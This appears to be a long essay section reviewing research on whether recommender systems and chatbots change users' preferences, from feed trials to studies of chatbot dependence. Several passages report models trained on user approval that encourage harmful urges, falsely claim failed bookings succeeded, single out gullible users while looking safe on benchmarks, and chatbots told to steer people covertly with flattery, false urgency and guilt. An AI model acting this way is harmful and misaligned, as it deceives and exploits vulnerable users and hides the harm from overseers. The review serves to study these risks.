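In one example, a man does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he returns to his earlier state. In each state, he thinks the system should always act on the preferences he has in that state, so no policy is best according to both sets of preferences.

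Designers might score each step by the man's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained to maximise clicks over time does this without anyone deciding that it should, because people click according to what they want at the time. In their example, the first conspiracy theory scores minus 100 and every later one scores plus 100, so any system that plans more than two steps ahead will convert him. As in the worked example, later gains outweigh an initial loss.

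Scoring every step by a user's initial preferences would protect him from being drawn into conspiracy theories, unless he already believed them when the system first learned what he wanted. In that case, the system would go on feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's views at the outset and keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts the client would otherwise have come to question.

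This choice does not remove the incentive to influence people either. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he never acts on this ambition. An assistant that served it would push him into becoming a poet, and he would then hate that life.

Scoring the system by users' final preferences works no better. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that people end up more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health, so it soothes hers. She ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though her earlier self would have been horrified. In the conspiracy example, final preferences make the incentive to convert the man even stronger, because he approves of the first conspiracy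 theory in retrospect and the system no longer has a loss to make up. Scoring by final preferences therefore has the same problem with endorsement as the strongest form of the worry, since the system can produce the approval by which it is judged.

Each of the eight scoring methods the paper compares either rewards some influence that people would probably not want or is so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. One of the cautious rules accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran point out that inaction always passes this test. Their own proposal includes a test of whether people would regret the outcome, judged by their final preferences. A system could pass that test by changing those preferences, so the influence budget would have to prevent this.

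We cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is bad. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, the same figures fit a girl who hates practising until she has done some, and then loves it. Most people would think her father was right to encourage her. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without any theory of whose preferences count. People usually know much more about the person they are helping than a count of clicks reveals.

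### Chatbots rewarded for approval

The simulated users in these models have a handful of tastes, and the recommenders can only choose items from a list, whereas a chatbot can say anything. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers train language models on users' approval. They pointed out that developers have good reasons to do so, since a user's thumbs-up is free and paid reviewers are expensive.

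The team began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. It held conversations with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave each conversation a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the others less so, and the cycle began again. There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users described urges such as drug use or violence and approved of replies that encouraged them.
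- Users who wanted to book a trip could not see that the booking tool had failed, and disapproved when the chatbot admitted it.
- Users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice and gave better ratings later if they went ahead and enjoyed it.
- Users with political opinions approved when the chatbot agreed with them.

Within a few cycles, the model was behaving harmfully in all four. It encouraged the urges, claimed that failed bookings had gone through, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme opinions. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

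Few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging their drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users responding this way. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and giving everyone else suitable advice. It did this even when the notes did not explicitly describe anybody as gullible.

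The remedies were disappointing. Williams and colleagues first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, but this hardly reduced the harm. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were poor at finding the problem in any case, since the trained model scored about the same as the original when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

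The researchers then had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions, and although filtering often helped, none was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lying, but the chatbot learned to win approval in a way that was harder to recognise, by talking users out of travelling. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

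The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before it replied, and the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. Such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers, but the result suggests that asking a system to explain itself would be a weak safeguard.

These results are good evidence that a model trained on approval can find people's weak points, even when few people have them, but weaker evidence that such training gives people new desires. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and in three of the four settings the model mostly exploited desires that users already had or facts they could not see. Only the advice setting involved people who had not made up their minds, and the team admits that this setting was unrealistic. Attempts to train over as many as ten exchanges were unstable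 and did not noticeably increase the harm.

These simulations involved no real people, but OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the problem also occurs outside them. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that fitting a model to each user risks manipulation, but considers the risk manageable if the same safety rules limit the fitting for everyone. That may be right in principle, but Williams and colleagues found harm concentrated on so few users that the average hid it, so a developer would have to check for harm among the users most at risk.

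### How far ahead deployed systems look

Outside simulations, the incentive to change users exists only if firms train their systems to optimise for results far enough ahead, or choose between systems based on results over long enough periods. Recommenders have traditionally been trained for short-term results. By 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues were describing training for long-term engagement, usually by reinforcement learning, as a growing trend. They named YouTube and Meta among the leaders and reported that such methods had brought significant gains in real use. Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote that Facebook had begun to build reinforcement learning into its platform.

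These accounts, now several years old, show that large firms have used the method, but not how much of any feed depends on it in 2026 or how much weight it gives to later rewards. With that weight set at g = 0.9, a recommender has an effective horizon of about ten steps. If each step is one item in a feed, that is a few minutes of scrolling, which is probably too short for the system to gain from changing anyone.

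People's tastes are also likely to change more slowly than in the worked example. If each narrow item had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the user, and all else were the same, a recommender would gain by changing the user only if it optimized for results about 250 items ahead. A firm could extend the horizon that far by treating each day as a single step, or by keeping whichever version of its software retains the most users after several months.

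## Short experiments: machines that steer people's choices

Real people may be harder to influence than simulated ones. Several teams have tried to steer them with software for a few minutes or an hour. These experiments test the means premise, that such influences can change what people want.

### Rewards placed to steer a choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came closest to automating what Skinner did with pigeons. Software that learns by trial and error needs far more trials than volunteers can supply, so they first built a stand-in for the volunteers. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task until it could predict a person's next choice. Then they used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, rewarding it whenever the stand-in did what the researchers wanted. After this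 training, they tested the adversary on real people, whom they hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, at 40 cents each plus any winnings.

In the first task, people chose 100 times between two squares on a screen. Each choice brought either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay, so as to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 smiley faces to each square, so it could not favour the target by giving it more rewards. The stand-in had learned from 484 people. When the adversary was tested on 157 others, they chose the target 70 per cent of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with an even split, which one might naively expect when both squares carry the same number of rewards.

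In simulated sessions, the adversary assigned most of the other square's smiley faces to moments when the person was about to pick the target, so the person didn't find them. It rewarded the target several times in a row at first, then only occasionally, which saved rewards for later and hardly weakened the preference. If the person strayed, it briefly gave more rewards for the target. Some simulated people tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try at the other square, and the adversary learned to assign the other square's smiley face at that moment.

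The adversary learned these tactics without being programmed to use them or given a theory of behaviour. One of them, occasional reward after a run of regular reward, is a schedule Skinner would have recognised. But the adversary needed records of the kind of learner it would face. In simulation, an adversary trained on the human stand-in steered that stand-in to the target 76 per cent of the time, but steered a simple Q-learning program there only 55 per cent of the time. An adversary trained on Q-learning did equally poorly against the human stand-in.

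The second task tested attention. People saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for nine in every ten, but hold back when a rarer shape appeared. Here the adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 for people who saw a random one. The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but had not bunched them so closely that everyone would be on guard.

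The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a volunteer received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any part of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the volunteer sent, and the partner chose how much to return. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as it could, played 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another version, trained to even out the two players' earnings, played 155 people and left a smaller gap in earnings than either the first version or the random partner did.

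These results are good evidence for the means premise about acts, but there is no sign that the software changed what anybody wanted. With rewards of a cent each and fixed totals, it moved people's choices 20 percentage points from an even split, even though it had been trained only on a model and had never interacted with these people before. The people choosing between squares wanted smiley faces throughout, and they chose the target because, in their experience, it paid better. That was a reasonable conclusion from a sample the software had rigged. In the attention task it exploited lapses, and in the trust game it exploited people's willingness to repay good treatment with more investment.

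### Software that makes groups cooperate

The version of the adversary that shared earnings fairly suggests that the same method could be used peacefully. In many group games, everyone gains if all contribute, but each player earns more by contributing nothing, so cooperation usually declines as the game goes on. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, ran such a game with 1,024 people in 64 networks, where each person played with a few neighbours. To some networks they added bots that followed simple hand-written rules and intervened in people's choice of partners. In networks with these bots, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent at the start to 79.4 per cent at the end.

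McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the hand-written rules with a trained "social planner", which recommended making or breaking links between players. The 208 people in its 13 groups played for real money and finished with an average cooperation rate of 77.7 per cent. The rate was 42.8 per cent among 176 people in 11 groups whose links never changed. McKee and colleagues tested another 24 groups with earlier strategies that separated people who refused to contribute from those who contributed. The planner learned a more conciliatory approach, moving the refusers into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods.

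Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave a planner control of money instead of links. An earlier version of the paper, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), describes the first experiment in detail. Four players drew on a common pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner divided some or all of the pool among them, and each player chose how much to give back, with interest, and how much to keep. The game lasted 40 rounds unless the pool ran out first, but the players did not know that. Like Dezfouli and colleagues, the team trained virtual players on records of real ones, then trained the planner on the virtual players. The planner's reward was the total the players took home.

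The experiment had 640 participants in 160 groups, with 40 groups for each of four ways of dividing the pool. An equal split lets people share in others' contributions without contributing themselves. A split in proportion to what each player gave back last time removes that temptation, but a player who gives nothing once never receives anything again. The mixed rule was halfway between the two.

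| How the pool was divided | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that lasted with all four players still in |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | 5% |
| Half equally, half in proportion | 30% | 30% |
| In proportion to the last contribution | 60% | 0% |
| By the trained planner | 65% | about 36% |

Players under the trained planner took home about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, the best of the other three, and shared it more evenly. The planner's advantage in keeping everybody in the game was smaller, since the mixed rule kept all four players to the end nearly as often. The planner gave out a lot when the pool was full and cut off players who kept too much, but usually only for a few rounds. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitated the planner. It did about as well, and players liked it more. A readable rule also answers part of Sparrow's objection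 to the God Machine, because people can see what it will do to them and argue about it.

In both kinds of experiment, the software changed people's circumstances. A player whose new neighbours all contribute has a better reason to contribute than one whose neighbours don't, and a player who has just gone two rounds without an allocation has learned that keeping everything can lead to receiving nothing. Either player might cooperate more without any change in their desires. A later paper, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), extends the game to networks of local pools and requires the planner to influence cooperation by allocating resources, not by controlling individuals directly.

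These games also don't show whether the players understood the benefits of cooperating or had merely learned to go along. Cooperation made the group richer, so the only reason to refuse was selfish. Players might have had a good reason if the pool had paid for something harmful. Many still acted on the selfish reason, and about a third of the groups under Koster's planner exhausted the pool before the end.

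The reported cooperation rates come from games in which the planner was still intervening, so they give little evidence about whether people would keep cooperating afterwards. An experiment with a simple nudge gives some reason to doubt that they would. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) had people draw on a shared resource, with a suggested amount already filled in for some of them. Compared with a group that saw no suggestion, people took more when the suggestion was greedy and less when it was modest. Both effects wore off during the experiment, that of the modest suggestion sooner.

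### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how a chatbot with a hidden aim affects people's choices. The 233 participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral version was told to help the user. The manipulative version was told to push one particular bad option without revealing this, under a scoring scheme that gave it 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for a different bad option, and none for the best one. The third version had the same aim and also a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and guilt. All three had some information about the user's personality from a questionnaire.

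Each participant worked through three imaginary situations. Half of the participants had to choose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and a place to buy clothes online. The other half had to choose how to respond to low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase might be a product that did not exist, or one with a low price but a costly subscription. A harmful response to the quarrel might be to withdraw or to take all the blame. Participants rated the four options out of ten, talked with the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The session took about an hour.

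| Share of cases in which the person's favourite moved | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Personal troubles: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Personal troubles: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for purchases. These are the ones in its results and tables.)

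The hidden aim roughly doubled harmful changes in purchases and tripled them in personal matters. The list of tactics added almost nothing, so a firm would not need a psychologist to get a similar result. The chatbot with the list used pleasant tactics far more than unpleasant ones. In personal matters, 46 per cent of its replies encouraged the user to imagine how good the option would feel, while only 5 per cent used guilt. Skinner would have expected pleasant tactics to cause less resistance, and few people objected. More than three-quarters of participants in every group called their chatbot helpful. For purchases, 13 per cent of those with the manipulative version remarked that it seemed to have a motive of its own, compared with 29 per cent of those with the version that had the tactics. For personal matters, both figures were below 10 per cent. Nobody had asked participants about this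 directly, so more may have been suspicious.

Sabour and colleagues counted a move from one harmful option to another as a harmful change, so not everyone in those rows had started with the best choice. The purchases were also imaginary, so nobody stood to lose money.

What the ratings measure matters more for the means premise. In the conversations about purchases, participants' average rating of the option the chatbot was pushing rose from 5.5 to 7.0, while the rating of the same option barely changed with the neutral chatbot. Participants had been instructed to want a tracker with certain features at a certain price, and the chatbot misled them about which product met those needs, though Sabour and colleagues describe the result as a shift in preferences. Deception of this kind can do a lot of damage, but a person who discovers the truth will usually want to undo its effects. Participants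 were harder to influence in the personal situations, which come closer to a change in desire because how to treat a friend after a quarrel depends partly on what one cares about.

Advertisers have a more ordinary reason to build such chatbots. Brian Jay Tang and Kang G. Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, described one of their experiments in an article republished by Inside Retail. They asked 179 people to do everyday online tasks with one of three chatbots. One was typical of those already on the web, one included unlabelled advertisements, and one included labelled advertisements. A person who wanted a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a particular calorie-counting app. The participants did not know that the study was about advertising.

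Tang and Shin report that the advertisements influenced people's choices of product and that most people did not realise this. Chatbots carrying advertisements did 3 to 4 per cent worse on many tasks, yet many participants preferred them and found them friendlier. Some said they had "outsourced" their decisions entirely. This evidence rests partly on people's own accounts of what swayed them, which are not always reliable. But the preference for the worse chatbot matters for the lack-of-correction premise, since people seldom abandon an adviser they like.

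### Whether a warning helps

Telling people about hidden influence is the obvious way to protect them from it, but Tang and Shin's experiment suggests that a small label offers only weak protection. Half the people whose chatbot labelled its advertisements said they had not noticed any advertising.

A more insistent warning works better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 488 Americans in a half-hour online session. Each person first rated how true eight statements seemed, from 0 to 100, then discussed one of them with a chatbot instructed to push a harmful view. The chatbot might, for example, nudge someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. For 238 of the participants, a notice after the chatbot's third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each suspect reply. Clicking the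 tag highlighted the words in question, named the tactic and explained whose interest it might serve. The other 250 talked to the same chatbot with no warnings.

Belief in the chatbot's view rose by 15.3 points without the warnings and by 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78 per cent. Part of the rise in both groups may not be due to persuasion, because the software offered people topics they had rated low, and low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. This would affect both groups equally, so it does not explain the difference between them. Some of the difference could come from people who were persuaded but did not like to admit it after so many warnings.

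People who saw the warnings thought much less of the chatbot's ethics, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. In about 40 per cent of their messages they went along with the conversation without any resistance, and those who did so most tended to shift most. When they pushed back, they usually argued with what the chatbot had said. Fewer than one message in twenty challenged its motives. Smith and colleagues do not claim that arguing back protected people, since those who argue may already be harder to persuade.

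A larger obstacle to using such warnings outside an experiment is that they relied on the chatbot writing down its intended tactic before each reply, which a real manipulator would not do. Smith and colleagues tried having a language model detect the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. If people who have studied the tactics disagree this much about which sentences are manipulative, it is hard to see how a warning label could be accurate.

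In the strongest form of the worry, there may be no hidden plan to reveal. A chatbot can learn to flatter users because they reward flattery, without being instructed to mislead them. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on this by Myra Cheng and colleagues, whose title gives its result: *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. These intentions include people's willingness to repair a quarrel. A notice reading "this chatbot tends to agree with you" would be true, but it probably wouldn't persuade most people to stop using the chatbot.

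### Lasting desires and the freedom to leave

To show that software had changed someone's desires, an experimenter would have to remove it and see what the person chose later, as psychologists did with the nursery school children and their drawings. Sabour's and Smith's teams each measured people only once after the conversation, in the same session, and then had to tell them about the deception, because it would be wrong to send them home with a harmful belief. But the debriefing also removes the effect that a long-term study would need to follow, and both teams say such studies have yet to be done.

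One effect lasted at least a few minutes after Smith and colleagues revealed the chatbot's purpose. People in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. If the drop in trust persisted, it would count against the strongest form of the worry, because people who have caught one adviser misleading them may be warier of the next.

The volunteers also had little choice about staying. Sabour's participants needed at least ten turns of conversation to finish each situation, and Smith's needed at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not show whether people would have stopped talking to the chatbot, which for many might have been the best defence. The greedy partner in the trust game was guaranteed ten rounds with each investor. Outside the laboratory, an investor who felt cheated in round six could find another partner, and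 a partner that lost investors this way might have learned to cheat less.

Short experiments can also understate what software might do. The adversary that placed smiley faces had finished its training before the experiment began, and it never learned from its failures with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggested that experimenters whose first attempt fails should retrain the stand-in on the new results, train the adversary again and repeat. They expected this to succeed often. A firm with millions of users could do the same every night, with users who had chosen to come back.

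## Randomised trials lasting weeks or months: social media feeds and chatbots

Academics seldom have millions of returning users to learn from, but several teams have changed the feed or chatbot that people use in daily life and left the change in place for weeks or months. They chose at random who would get it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance allows, the change is the likely cause. Such trials can test the practice premise, that systems already in use change people. They are less informative about whether any effects persist, because hardly any of the teams went back to people after the change had ended.

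### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest trials took place around the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics to alter some users' feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, with their consent, for three months.

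The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw. On Facebook, people who had it saw 15 per cent more political content and 69 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. They also spent much less time on both platforms. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in political attitudes, including affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

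According to the science news service Scimex, untrustworthy sources supplied only 2.6 per cent of the average Facebook feed, so a 69 per cent rise adds about two posts in every hundred.

Other trials in the same project had similar results. In one, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports no detectable effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates, in samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Most of the presidential advertisements had gone to the party's own supporters, who needed little persuading. Another trial, with a sample of about 23,000, removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Their attitudes did not change either, but they knew markedly less of the news, according to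 Princeton SPIA (2023), the university's school of public affairs. The lack of an effect on attitudes is more convincing because trials of this size could detect a change in knowledge.

But all these trials took something away from people who had used it for years. If ranking had changed their opinions by 2019, and the new opinions had lasted, removing it for three months in 2020 would have shown no effect. The null results are therefore as consistent with a feed that has a lasting influence on opinions as with one that has none.

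### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching a ranked feed on and of switching it off. In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed, the default, and a chronological one. Working independently of X, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed, and about half of these were moved to the ranked one. The other 3,759 had used the ranked feed, and about half of them were moved to the chronological one.

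The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Each interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | No significant effect |
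| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | No significant effect |
| All opinions on policy and news together | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | No significant effect | No significant effect |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move an average user past about 5 per cent of the others. Among people switched to the ranked feed, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off did not move opinions in the opposite direction. That part of the trial had three times as many people, so an opposite shift of the same size would almost certainly have shown up.

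The accounts people followed may explain this result. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw under each setting. The ranking promoted conservative posts and posts by political activists, and it cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27 per cent to 11 per cent. Some people then followed activists whom the feed had shown them. Among users whose followed accounts the team could check, 11.7 per cent of those switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who kept their original setting (a difference of 3.7 percentage points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.0).

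A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these choices would still affect what people saw if they went back to it. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that people had, or would have had, at the end of the trial. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) in the feeds of people who had been given the ranking.

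This is the best evidence for the persistence premise in any of the feed trials, but it is indirect. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from the contrast between two groups that had chosen different feeds before the trial began. They never switched the ranking on for someone, switched it off again and asked months later what the person thought. The two groups also differed in other ways. Users of the chronological feed were older and better educated, for example. The contrast remained after adjusting for such differences, though the team allows that some unmeasured trait, such as a wish for control, may explain part of it. An influence that lasts through the list of accounts a person follows is also fragile, because anyone can unfollow an account in a second.

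It is less clear that the ranking changed what people wanted. An opinion of President Zelensky is partly a belief about what he has done. Views about which problems the government should tackle first are closer to preferences, and these did shift, though party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that deep political identities may need much longer than several weeks to change. That is possible, but the trial provides no evidence for it. Gauthier and colleagues also did not test whether X gained anything from the new opinions. Polarisation did not rise, so the trial does not support Stuart Russell's claim that feeds push people to extremes to make them predictable.

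### Whether the null results generalise

Researchers disagree about what the Meta trials imply for feeds in general. Gauthier and colleagues think the direction of the test explains much of the difference. They point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, losing the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. One in 2018 reduced polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, seemed to lower support for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that platforms can change an algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing.

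The platforms themselves may also differ. X was unusually political even before Elon Musk bought it, and Gauthier and colleagues accept that their results depend on the owner's preferences and the period studied. The people whose opinions changed were mostly Republicans and independents, who were already more receptive to conservative posts. A feed that promoted both sides equally might have had no average effect.

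The two teams disagree less than they seem to, because both measured affective polarisation and neither could change it. Settling their remaining disagreement would require turning ranking on for Facebook users who had never had it, and few such people are left.

### Feeds built to calm people down

Polarisation does shift slightly when researchers change which posts a feed ranks highly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their browser extension moved posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer such posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

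Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much longer trial around the same election. For six months, they compared five new ways of ranking posts with the platforms' own rankings among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X. One moved posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning up the feed and moved insults and outrage down. Another added articles from reputable news outlets of varied politics, and a third looked for posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal group taking a conservative position.

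Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a statistically significant but very small effect. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people felt cooler towards their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, and people rated their recent experiences on the platforms slightly worse.

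The researchers expect that such a ranking would have a larger effect if a platform adopted it. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, whereas most people read social media on their phones. It also could not change what anyone posted, but if everyone's feed favoured calmer posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them.

Persistence requires effects that accumulate, and the two trials give a rough indication of whether they do. Six months of new rankings changed people's feelings no more than ten days of moving hostile posts. The comparison is loose because the methods differed, but Stray and colleagues also think that users had adjusted within about three months and that the effect had levelled off by the end. They call the effect sustainable because a platform could leave the ranking in place indefinitely, just as the attendants at Anna State Hospital could have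 kept handing out tokens. The last survey took place while the extension was still running, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings would have lasted once it was removed.

The new rankings reduced time spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. This bears on the incentive premise, because any change to a ranking that was already the best possible one for holding attention should reduce use. X's own ranking therefore fell short of the perfect optimisation that the stronger versions of the worry tend to assume.

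A company might also use feeds like these to make a population more peaceful without telling anyone. The volunteers had agreed to take part but did not know which ranking they had. Robert Sparrow's question about who decides what counts as moral applies even to a benign project like this one. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it.

### Habit and self-control

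People can also form a habit of using a feed, whatever it shows. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for this in 2020 by studying how about 2,000 American adults used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They separated two causes of heavy scrolling. Habit formation means that using an app today makes a person want it more later. A self-control problem means that a person uses it more than they would have chosen in advance.

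To test for habit, the researchers paid some people to use the apps less for three weeks. If use depended only on how attractive the apps were that day, it should have returned to normal immediately after the payments ended. People cut their use by 56 minutes a day while they were being paid. Over the next three weeks, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who weren't paid to cut back, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. The break had weakened the habit, but the apps were still on their phones and the habit was returning.

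The researchers tested self-control by letting people limit their own future screen time, which someone who always sticks to their plans would have no reason to do. People did set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day without payment.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to both results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. The figure depends on the model, since nobody can observe how much the same people would use social media with perfect self-control. People also seemed to ignore how today's use affects tomorrow's desire, and were only partly aware of their self-control problems. In a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that habit worsens the problem over time, because each lapse makes the next more tempting.

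This is good evidence that widely used products affect what people want, at least by making them want more of the product. It does not fit very well with the strongest form of the worry, in which people approve of the change. The participants who set limits did not approve of their habit, and they used the first convenient tool to correct it.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting one

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally go together, but a heavy smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

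Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured the two separately. They used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings anyone can modify. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity made it warm and eager for a relationship, with jokes, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Subtracting the pattern made it cold and formal. They made five versions with different degrees of warmth to compare their effects, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and others discussed British politics.

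After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first.

People came to want the conversations more over the month, as measured mainly by how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. This sadness rose in every group, but it rose fastest with the warm versions, where people felt 6 points sadder. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm version were also 5.8 points keener to seek an AI's company in future (3.2 to 8.5), after allowing for how keen they had been at the start. Meanwhile, their sense that the chatbot understood them declined, also fastest with the warm versions.

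Conditioning would predict this pattern, because a reinforcer can make an act more frequent whether or not the person enjoys it. Each rewarding conversation makes the person a little more likely to start another, and this effect builds up over many sessions. The pleasure doesn't build up in this way and shrinks as the novelty fades, so the urge to start a conversation can keep growing after the enjoyment has begun to fall.

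Other explanations fit too. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot, and people may be sad to see any pleasant routine end. The trial also required them to talk every weekday, so Kirk and colleagues could not observe whether they would have come back unprompted, the behaviour a theory of conditioning is meant to explain. The only test of behaviour was whether people would spend extra time saying goodbye. Of the participants, 44 per cent did, but overall they did so no more often with the warm versions than with the cold ones.

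Participants also varied widely around these averages. Liking and wanting rose together in 45 per cent of them. In 23 per cent, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Most of the people who showed it would therefore probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The estimate rises to one extra person in 11 when people given a warm chatbot also talk about their feelings.

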